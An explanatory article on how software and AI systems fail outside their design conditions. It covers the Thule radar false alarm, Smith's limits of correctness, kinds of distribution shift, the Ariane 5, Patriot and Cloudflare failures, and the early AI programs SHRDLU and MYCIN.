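# How software and AI systems fail outside the conditions they were designed for

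## What it means for a system to be brittle

In engineering and computing, a brittle system tends to work well under the conditions its builders planned for and to fail sharply outside them. The word comes from the study of materials. Glass holds its shape under load and then snaps, whereas copper would bend first. Programmers call software brittle when it handles familiar data for years and breaks on an unfamiliar record. Machine learning researchers call a model brittle when it scores well on data like its training data and badly on other data. In each case, good results under the planned conditions give little warning of what will happen outside them.

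### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the US Air Force was building to give at least fifteen minutes' notice of an attack. There were no missiles. The station had detected its own radar pulses reflected off the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with this false alarm and explains that the system's designers had not predicted the reflection.

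Thomas Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study written for the Air Defense Command, describes antennas 165 feet high and 400 feet wide that swept two flat fans of radar energy across the sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7. A climbing missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. The moon did the same, with twenty minutes between the two crossings. Its distance, more than eighty times the radar's estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, should have ruled it out. But a radar measures distance by the delay between a pulse and its echo, and if it sends new pulses before the old ones have come back, it can match a late echo to the wrong pulse. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds to return and looked on the screens just like echoes from much nearer missiles.

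In November 1957, according to Ray's summary, the Air Force required a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The summary does not include the moon. The station had been in service for four days when the alarm came, at the system's highest level.

People caught the error, though the accounts differ on how. Smith credits common sense: international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. Ray says they caught it because no predictions of impact followed the alarm. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* reports that the verification took about 15 to 20 minutes. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, the physicist David Wright (2015) notes that some sources describe a calm check and others a sense of panic.

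Engineers then kept moon echoes from reaching the computer, and the moon caused no more false alarms. Smith closes his essay by warning that there will always be another moonrise, and other unexpected problems did appear at Thule within a year. Vehicles driving near the antennas caused electrical interference that produced false reports. Satellites and their fragments later set off alarms at Thule and at the second station, in Alaska, until engineers installed another modification in July 1961.

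### What a proof of correctness proves

Smith wrote for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. At the time, the US Defense Department was spending many millions of dollars on program verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs are correct. Smith said such a proof would not have prevented the alarm.

He argues that designers begin with a model of the world that keeps some details and drops the rest. In the terms of that model, they write a specification, which states what the system should do, and a program, which lays out step by step how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. That is a real result, but it only relates two descriptions that share one model. It doesn't relate the model or the specification to the world. If the model leaves out the moon, so does the specification,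 and even a flawless proof would not have prevented the Thule alarm.

Even in arithmetic, a program can meet its specification without doing what the programmer wanted. Suppose the specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 as a factor. The programmer adds that condition, and the next version may return −1 and −14. Smith thought "correctness" was a misleading word for this kind of result and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

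Specifying a physical product is even harder, because nobody can list everything that matters. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that fixes its temperature (3 to 6 degrees Centigrade), power use, cost and volume. A refrigerator could meet these terms and still weigh a ton or fling projectiles when the door opens. A good refrigerator could also violate them. If a customer runs a toaster inside it, the temperature will go out of range, but most people would blame the customer. The contract depends on unwritten assumptions about use. The *design conditions* of a system are the inputs, surroundings and uses that its builders assumed, whether or not they wrote them down.

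Programs that have been proved correct can still fail in this way. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, from the newsletter Computer Things, discusses "leftpad", a function that pads text on the left to a given width. One version has a machine-checked proof, yet it adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter with several marks, because the computer stores as several characters what a reader sees as one. The proof is about stored characters, but someone who wants a neat column needs the padding to match the visible ones.

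Researchers disagree about how much this should trouble people who verify software. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson agrees with Smith. The blogger egdaylight quotes her view that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other, and that nearly all accidents involving software begin with unsafe requirements. Peter Ladkin, another specialist in system safety, calls Smith's conclusion drastic and reads him as holding that a design based on a model rules out rigorous verification. Smith's essay makes a milder claim, only that a proof cannot show the model is accurate. He grants that proofs are useful, since trying to write one forces programmers to spell out their model and often turns up simple bugs.

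### Brittle, unreliable or gracefully degrading

A system is brittle when it performs well under the conditions it was designed for but its performance falls sharply outside them. Smith gives the everyday example of a traffic light that changes when a metal detector under the road senses a car. The light works well for drivers but stays red for a cyclist whose bike has too little iron to trigger the detector.

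A system that often fails under the conditions it was designed for is unreliable rather than brittle. An example is a vending machine that rejects one good coin in ten. The remedy also differs, because the machine's owner can find the fault by testing it with ordinary coins for an afternoon, whereas an afternoon of testing with ordinary cars will never reveal the problem with bicycles.

*Graceful degradation* is a gradual loss of performance as conditions move away from those a system was designed for. As a car with an analogue radio drives away from the transmitter, hiss increases and the music gets harder to follow, so the driver has plenty of warning before the station disappears. Much of the danger in brittle systems comes from the lack of such warning before they fail.

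It can be hard to say which conditions are outside the bounds of a system that learns from data, because the conditions its builders declare may differ from those its training data covers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the declared conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the detector may never learn it if it appears in only a few training images. The detector may also miss a sign that the data did cover, because of how it was trained. To a buyer who relies on the declared conditions, only the Chinese sign is out of bounds, and the other two errors look like unreliability. An engineer who knows the training data would put the rare sign out of bounds as well. Anyone who calls a system brittle therefore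 needs to specify which bounds they mean.

### Distribution shift

Machine learning has a mathematical way to describe a change of conditions. A supervised learning problem, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets it out, begins with a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the right answer, such as "cyclist". The distribution gives the chance of meeting each pair. *Distribution shift* means that the chances in use differ from the chances in training:

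P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

This matters because of what training does. The usual method picks the model f with the smallest average loss on n training examples,

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures how wrong an answer is. As n grows, this average approaches the model's true expected loss, provided that the examples come from the distribution the model will face. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that the guarantee lapses once the two distributions differ. The position resembles the one Smith described. A good score on test data from the same source ties the model to that source, and leaves open whether the source resembles the place of use.

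The joint distribution of x and y can be factored as P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y), and the common kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

In **covariate shift** the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same:

P_train(x) ≠ P_deploy(x), with P(y | x) unchanged.

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a cyclist is the same after dark, but the pixels are different. Fog, a worn camera mounting, or importing a car built for American roads into Britain can cause a similar shift in the images.

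In **label shift** the answers become more or less common, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before:

P_train(y) ≠ P_deploy(y), with P(x | y) unchanged.

Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. In a quiet month, when 2% of patients have flu, about 14% of patients with a fever have flu. At the height of flu season, when 20% of patients have flu, that figure rises to about 67%. The symptoms of flu are the same, but a model trained on data from the quiet month will underestimate how likely flu is and miss many cases.

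In **concept shift** the right answer for the same input changes:

P_train(y | x) ≠ P_deploy(y | x), and P(x) may stay as it was.

If a government lowers the income limit for a benefit, it should reject some applications that it would previously have approved, even though the forms are identical.

Researchers use the terms for these shifts differently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the appearance of a new class of object, while Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for any change in P(y | x), including the case where a classifier for cats and dogs is shown a fox. The kind of shift can also depend on what a system records. On the screens at Thule, the moon and a missile gave the same x with a different y, which is the pattern of concept shift. If the equipment had recorded the full 2.6 seconds of travel, the moon would have given an x that no missile could produce,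 and the same moonrise would have been covariate shift.

Covariate shift can lower a score without any change in the model, as some invented numbers show. Take a classifier that is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images, and let q be the share of images that come from the night. Its overall accuracy is

0.95(1 − q) + 0.60q = 0.95 − 0.35q.

The classifier scores 94.65% when 1% of the images are taken at night and 77.5% when half are. Its internal settings and its accuracy on each kind of image are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the change in mixture. The weakness is also easy to miss at the 1% level. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are taken at night, and the classifier gets 40 of those wrong, compared with 495 errors on daytime images. Someone who looks through all 535 errors will find that about one in thirteen is a night image, and could easily conclude that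 darkness is a minor problem.

The classifier's accuracy might fall steadily through dusk, or it might stay at 95% until the street lamps come on and then drop. The two accuracies are consistent with either pattern, so a tester needs images from the hours in between to determine whether the classifier is brittle.

### Two explanations of a success

Suppose another classifier tells dogs from cats in 95% of its test photographs. It may have a general ability to recognise the animals. Or the dogs may have stood on grass and the cats lain on sofas, so that the background was enough to tell them apart. Either could produce the same score. Tamang and colleagues give reason to take the second explanation seriously, because models trained in the usual way often learn features that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no stable connection to it elsewhere. Such a feature is called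 a *shortcut*.

A setting can be easy even when the data contain no shortcuts. Smith borrows the computer scientist Terry Winograd's idea of "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear and regular in advance. Warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport come close to this, but conflict negotiations do not. Builders sometimes make a setting easy on purpose, which the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls enveloping. A system that succeeds only in an easy setting is fine as long as it stays there and its owners know why it works.

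To separate the two explanations, a tester can keep the task the same and change the setting, for example by using photos of dogs on sofas and cats on lawns. If the classifier has a general ability, its score should stay near 95%. If it relied on the background, its score should collapse, and it should label cats on lawns as dogs. Most real results will fall between these two, because a system can have some general ability and still get some help from its setting.

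The comparison is fair only if the task has stayed the same. The right answers must not have changed, and the new photographs should be no harder for people, which the testers can check by giving both sets to human volunteers. The source of the new setting also matters. Smith observes that a simulation, like a proof, tests a program only against its designers' model, because the designers build the simulation from that model. If the engineers at Thule had left the moon out of a simulation, the system could have correctly sorted ten thousand simulated missiles and as many meteors, and the test still wouldn't have shown how it would respond to the moon.

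## Ariane 5, the Patriot battery at Dhahran and the Cloudflare outage

Before the first launch of Ariane 5, a European rocket, engineers ran many simulated flights in which a software model replaced the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The real unit contained an error that the model did not reproduce. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

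The heads of the European and French space agencies appointed an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Good physical evidence supports the chain of causes set out in the board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). Searchers found both measuring units in the swamp and savanna east of the launch pad, and investigators could read the fault from the units' memories. A later simulation using the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

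### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

The unit, an inertial reference system, contains gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. It calculates the rocket's angles and velocities and sends them to the main on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran on standby, so that the main computer could switch to it immediately if the active unit failed.

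The units' design, and especially their software, came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. The software included a routine that aligns the unit before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north. The routine assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known position. After liftoff, it treats real movement as sensor error, and its results are meaningless. It still kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

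One of its results, the horizontal bias, depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program converted the bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the bias became too large for 16 bits.

| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
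|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, with the alignment routine set to run for another 50 seconds |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the standby unit, which shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The conversion fails in the active unit, which also shuts down |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |
| 47 | The alignment routine would have stopped |

As the active unit failed, it sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern instead of measurements. The main computer processed the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the aerodynamic load tore the boosters from the main stage.

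The alignment routine was still running because Ariane 4 had needed it in case the countdown was halted. Flight mode on that rocket began nine seconds before ignition, and four seconds later the rocket started operations that took several hours to reset. If the launch team halted the countdown between those two moments, it could in principle try again quickly, but realigning would take 45 minutes or more and the launch window might close. The engineers therefore kept the routine running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to regain control. The launch team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but its builders kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. Lions presumes that they thought it unwise to change a program that worked well.

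Ariane 4's long run of successful flights was no evidence that the conversion would be safe on a faster rocket. Over the first 40 seconds of Ariane 4's flight path, the horizontal bias could not get near the limit of the 16-bit format. Leaving a working program alone is often sensible, since any change can introduce new mistakes, but this program had worked well on Ariane 4's path, not on a faster rocket's.

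The software's developers knew that such conversions could fail. They examined every operation that might cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a conversion takes computing time, and they had set a target of at most 80% for the computer's workload, so they protected only four of the variables. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

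The error occurred in a routine that no longer served any purpose, and it ended the flight only because the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception (an error that interrupts a program's normal running). The Ariane engineers had mainly considered random hardware faults, for which it is reasonable for the broken unit to stop and let its twin take over. However, a stopped unit cannot restart in flight, because the rocket's orientation is too hard to recalculate. Lions's board thought both computers could have kept supplying their best estimates.

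The tests also failed to reveal the error. The supplier rigorously tested the unit for environmental conditions beyond those expected for Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. Although engineers cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration on the ground, they can feed the unit artificial accelerometer signals while a turntable rotates it. According to the board, such a test would have exposed the fault.

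The full-flight simulations were another chance to find the fault. The original plan was to include the real units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead. It regarded the units as already fully qualified, and the test electronics could not match their precision. Only a model could simulate the units' various failures, and the real unit worked in steps of one millisecond while the simulation worked in steps of six. The board accepted all these points as technically valid. It objected that a system test should show whether the whole system works in its new application, and that some loss of precision would have been acceptable to find that out.

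According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency committed after the failure to switch off alignment after lift-off, to stop shutting down the processor when it detected a fault, and to run real trajectories through the unit's electronics.

### A clock error at Dhahran

Ariane 5's software failed within 37 seconds, but in the Patriot, an American air-defence system, an error grew for days before it did any harm. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks. Saǧlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error* gives the toll as 28 American soldiers killed and 98 people injured.

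The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The Army had designed the Patriot to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. A battery would move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia, the Patriot stayed in a fixed position and faced ballistic missiles flying at about 3,750 miles per hour. By the time of the attack, the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours without a restart.

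When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be next. It then processes radar signals only from the range gate, a limited region around that point. If the object turns up there, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time since the last detection, so an error in time moves the range gate away from the missile.

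The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1. Computers store numbers in binary, and in binary 0.1 has no exact finite form, just as one third has none in decimal:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100… (in base 2)

The computer's registers held 24 bits, so the program had to cut the number off. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked backwards in July 1992 from the errors that GAO had reported. They fitted a value cut off after 23 binary digits, which equals 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). The shortfall at each tick of the clock is

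0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds.

In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, so the total is

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

GAO gives the resulting error in position for several running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

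The last row implies a target speed of 687 ÷ 0.3433, or about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, because GAO puts the target outside the range gate once the system has run for more than about 20 hours, when the shift is only 137 metres.

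Skeel noticed a problem with this explanation. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, and how long the battery has been switched on should not matter. Let t₁ and t₂ be the true times of two pulses, and let ε stand for 2⁻²⁰, the fraction by which the program shortens each time. If it shortens both times, the calculated interval is

t₂(1 − ε) − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε).

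This is wrong by about one part in a million, which is far too little to lose a missile.

Skeel made further inquiries and learned that programmers had modified the software, by then about 20 years old, to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One of the changes was a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. It could therefore subtract a time that it had converted the old way from one that it had converted the new way:

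t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁.

The additional term, εt₁, grows as long as the battery runs. After 100 hours, t₁ is 360,000 seconds and εt₁ is 0.3433 seconds, the same figure as before. If Skeel is right, an incomplete improvement made the old rounding error dangerous. He does not name his sources, and GAO's account does not mention the mixed routines. But his version explains why the error did not cancel, and GAO's does not.

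The Army had two weeks' warning. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders did not, because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials in that office told GAO that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, the limit follows in one step:

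8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours.

According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work out this limit. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the Project Office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The message did not give a number of hours, because the officials presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

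Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. A crew that knew about the 20-hour limit could have stayed well within it by restarting every twelve hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO attributes the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

The clock error grew by the same small amount every hour. Tracking became less reliable as the target moved away from the centre of the range gate, and stopped when the shift reached 50%. A gradual loss of accuracy is a warning only if someone measures it, and in this case the people with the recordings were in Israel.

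Even with a correct clock, the Patriot battery might not have saved the barracks. Skeel adds that others seriously doubted that Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all, so the battery might have tracked this one, fired and missed.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that sit between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, many of those visitors got an error page instead of the site they wanted. Cloudflare's chief executive published a detailed account the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). The outage was the company's worst since 2019, and it began when Cloudflare tried to make a database more secure.

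One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or an automated program. The model gives each request a "bot score", and customers can write rules that block requests based on this score. The model examines about 60 traits of each request, called features, which are listed in a file. Cloudflare generates a new version of this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of attack.

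To generate the file, a program looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. The columns were also listed under a second, underlying database, but the accounts that ran these queries could not see that listing, so the query returned each column only once. At 11:05 UTC engineers began changing permissions so that users could see information about every table they had access to. The same query then returned columns from both databases, and the file filled up with duplicates.

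The software that reads the file had a fixed limit of 200 features. Cloudflare reserves memory for the features in advance to make the software faster, and the limit stops memory use from growing without bound. About 60 features were in use, so 200 probably looked generous. Prince states that the bad file contained more than 200 features. He also writes in one place that the file doubled in size and in another that its rows more than doubled, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200. He does not explain the difference.

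Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic, to a new one, and the bad file affected the two versions differently. The new version is written in Rust, a programming language in which a function that may fail can return either a result or an error. A programmer can write instructions for both cases or use the command `unwrap`, which takes the result if there is one and otherwise halts that part of the program. The new proxy checked the number of features, found too many and returned an error. The next command, an `unwrap`, halted that part of the program, and visitors got an error page.

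The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, while customers who did not use it noticed nothing. Prince does not describe the code that produced the zeros, but a program would be expected to produce them if it started with a default score of zero and kept running when it could not calculate a better one.

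Neither behaviour is clearly better. The new proxy made the fault visible immediately, but it took down sites over a feature many of them could have done without for an afternoon. The old one kept those sites running, but customers' rules could not distinguish a zero meaning "probably a bot" from a zero meaning "no score available". Ariane 5's main computer similarly could not distinguish the diagnostic pattern from flight data. A safer design would let the traffic through and mark the score as missing, so that each customer could decide in advance how to handle a missing score.

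The engineers took a while to find the cause because the fault came and went. They were gradually changing permissions across a group of database machines, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had the change. It ran every five minutes, and each time the whole network could recover or fail again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

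### The A320 recall

Later that month, airlines had to replace or modify a flight-control computer on thousands of Airbus A320-family aircraft. Investigators have established less about the cause than headlines suggested. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). A notice from the French accident investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says the event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred while control was switching between two of these computers. The solar explanation comes from the manufacturer,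 Airbus (2025), which announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. For many of the roughly 6,000 aircraft affected, the remedy was essentially to undo a recent software update, as ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported. Eight months later, the European regulator EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) called a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation.

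### Who could have checked the assumptions

The people who left Ariane 5's horizontal bias unprotected had recorded their reasoning, but the source code did not refer to it directly. Partners at several levels of the project had agreed to the decision, and Lions found that the volume of documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, a literal case of the gap Smith described between specification and world. The supplier built the unit to that specification. To find the error, someone had to compare the limit in the code with the planned flight path, and the project partners were in the best position to do so. The board recommended that the documents for each piece of equipment state its restrictions on use, which would have put the limit and the flight path side by side.

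GAO reports that the Army did not expect the Patriot to run continuously for long periods. But as Ladkin (2015) points out in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, GAO does not say whether the system's requirements included a time limit, so it is unclear whether the crew at Dhahran exceeded a stated limit. Ladkin also argues that the programmers could have prevented the error either by storing the time since start-up accurately or by measuring time from a more recent event, such as the start of the current radar scan, so that the number never became large enough for the rounding to matter. By February 1991 the Project Office had the information it needed to calculate the 20-hour limit, while the crews knew how long their systems had been running but not why that mattered.

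Cloudflare's query depended on the account seeing only one database, but the code did not state this assumption. One extra condition naming the database would have made the permission change harmless. The limit of 200 features was explicit, and the new proxy checked it as intended, but the programmers had not provided a safe way to continue if the check failed. Engineers could also have compared each new feature file with the previous one before sending it out. Prince writes that Cloudflare will now check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users.

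### Why identical backups fail together

A backup is useful when the two units fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each inertial unit has a probability p of breaking down at random during a flight, and that p is one in a thousand. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing both units is p², or one in a million. Now suppose that both units run a program with the same error, and let c be the probability that something in the flight triggers it. The chance of losing both becomes approximately

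p² + c.

If c is 0.01, the total is 0.010001. A third identical unit would lower the first term to p³ but the total only to 0.010000001, because every copy of the program responds to the trigger in the same way. On Ariane 5, the planned trajectory was the trigger, so c was close to 1.

The standby unit failed first, about a twentieth of a second before the active one, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. Both units were physically healthy when they shut themselves down. Having a backup had even made the situation worse, because the rule that a unit should shut down after any error made sense only if the other unit was still working.

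Identical programs can fail at different times because they may be in different states. Six Patriot batteries protected the airfields and seaports of Dhahran, and GAO does not say how long the other five had been running or whether any could have covered the barracks. A battery with the same software that had restarted two hours before the attack would have had a range-gate shift of about 14 metres instead of 687. Restarting neighbouring batteries at different times could have provided some protection before the corrected software arrived.

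Having many machines did not protect Cloudflare from the bad file, because they all received it. At 13:05 engineers moved two services, one for storing data and one for controlling access to applications, back to an earlier version of the proxy, and the number of errors fell. This helped only partly, because the earlier version read the same file and produced wrong results of its own. To restore the rest of the network, the engineers stopped generating new files and sent out a copy from before the change.

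## Early AI programs that worked only in a narrow setting

The Ariane 5 and Patriot software each did one fixed job. Around 1970, artificial intelligence researchers began writing programs that seemed to do much broader work. One held a conversation in English, and another chose antibiotics about as well as specialists did. Both depended on a setting that people had prepared, and researchers and philosophers have argued ever since about how much of their success was due to the programs themselves.

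### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU as a doctoral student at MIT. A person typed English sentences, and the program moved toy blocks and pyramids around a simulated table and printed replies. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) argues that automatic translation had failed because the computer had no knowledge of what the sentences were about. In one example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the sentence ends with "they advocated revolution," it means the women. Readers work this out from what they know about councilmen and protesters. Winograd gave his program this kind of knowledge only about blocks.

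His sample dialogue begins with an order to pick up a big red block. The program handles it roughly as follows:

1. An input routine looks up each word in a dictionary of about 200 words, which gives the word's grammatical features and its meaning.
2. The grammar, itself a set of small programs, identifies the sentence as a command and "a big red block" as its object. As it finds each phrase, it calls other routines to check that the phrase makes sense.
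3. Those routines turn the phrase into a search: find an X such that X is a block, X is red and X is big. The search runs through the stored list of objects on the table.
4. The verb becomes a goal, which is to have the hand holding X. The procedure for that goal requires X to have nothing on top of it. A green block is sitting there, so the program sets itself another goal, to get rid of the green block, and that requires an empty space to put it in.
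5. The program finds a space, moves the green block, picks up the red one and prints "OK".

SHRDLU also kept a record of its goals. When the user asked why it had cleared off a cube, it named the goal the step had served. If the user kept asking why, it went up through its goals to the original order and replied that the user had asked for it.

Much of what SHRDLU did worked because the table held few objects and the program had a complete list of them. It needed no camera, because the size, shape, colour and position of every object were in memory from the start, and nothing moved unless the program moved it. Later in the dialogue, the user told it to put the blue pyramid on the block in the box. This could also mean that the pyramid now on the block should go into the box, but SHRDLU rejected that reading because its list contained no blue pyramid on a block. In an ordinary room, where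 a pyramid might be behind the sofa, failing to find one would not have ruled that reading out. For the same reason, when the user claimed that five blocks had been to the left of the box, the program could reply that there had been only four. It could assume that anything missing from its list did not exist in its world, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption.

Other parts of the program were more general. Winograd wanted the grammar to handle any reasonable sentence within the vocabulary, and he reports that the language programs had already been adapted to other uses. Users could also add words. When one user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program was able to build one only because the definition used things already on its list.

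In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd said that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line. A new question would probably work if it was close to one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make a program that he could hand to someone else. He thought the pressure to produce demonstrations had led AI researchers to build Potemkin villages, with too little behind the front.

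### MYCIN and ten patients with meningitis

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. It recommended antibiotics for infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. One of its rules, in plain English, runs:

*If the organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.*

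The 0.7 is a "certainty factor", an expert's judgement of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as

a + b(1 − a).

Factors of 0.7 and 0.4 therefore combine to give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The program worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts it needed, and asked the doctor for any that were missing. Its builders chose this method largely to avoid the problem Winograd had taken on, since a program that asks all the questions can work with answers of one or two words.

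Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the quality of the program's advice on ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases, making sure they included viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read a written summary of each case and prescribed treatment. MYCIN received the same information. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

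Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the expert judged it either equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to at least five of the eight experts (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
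|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5%, mean 55.5% | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first with 52 acceptable ratings to the best specialist's 50, but the comparison covered only ten patients. The result is good evidence that MYCIN matched the specialists but weak evidence that it was better. Its 65% acceptability rating does not mean that a third of its advice was dangerous, because the experts disagreed among themselves. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

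The comparison was fair to the human prescribers, who worked from the same summaries. But to produce those summaries, a doctor had already examined the patient, noticed the rash, ordered the tests and written down what seemed to matter. Every patient also had meningitis, so the study did not test whether the program could handle a patient with a different illness. Yu and colleagues called for further trials in a clinical environment.

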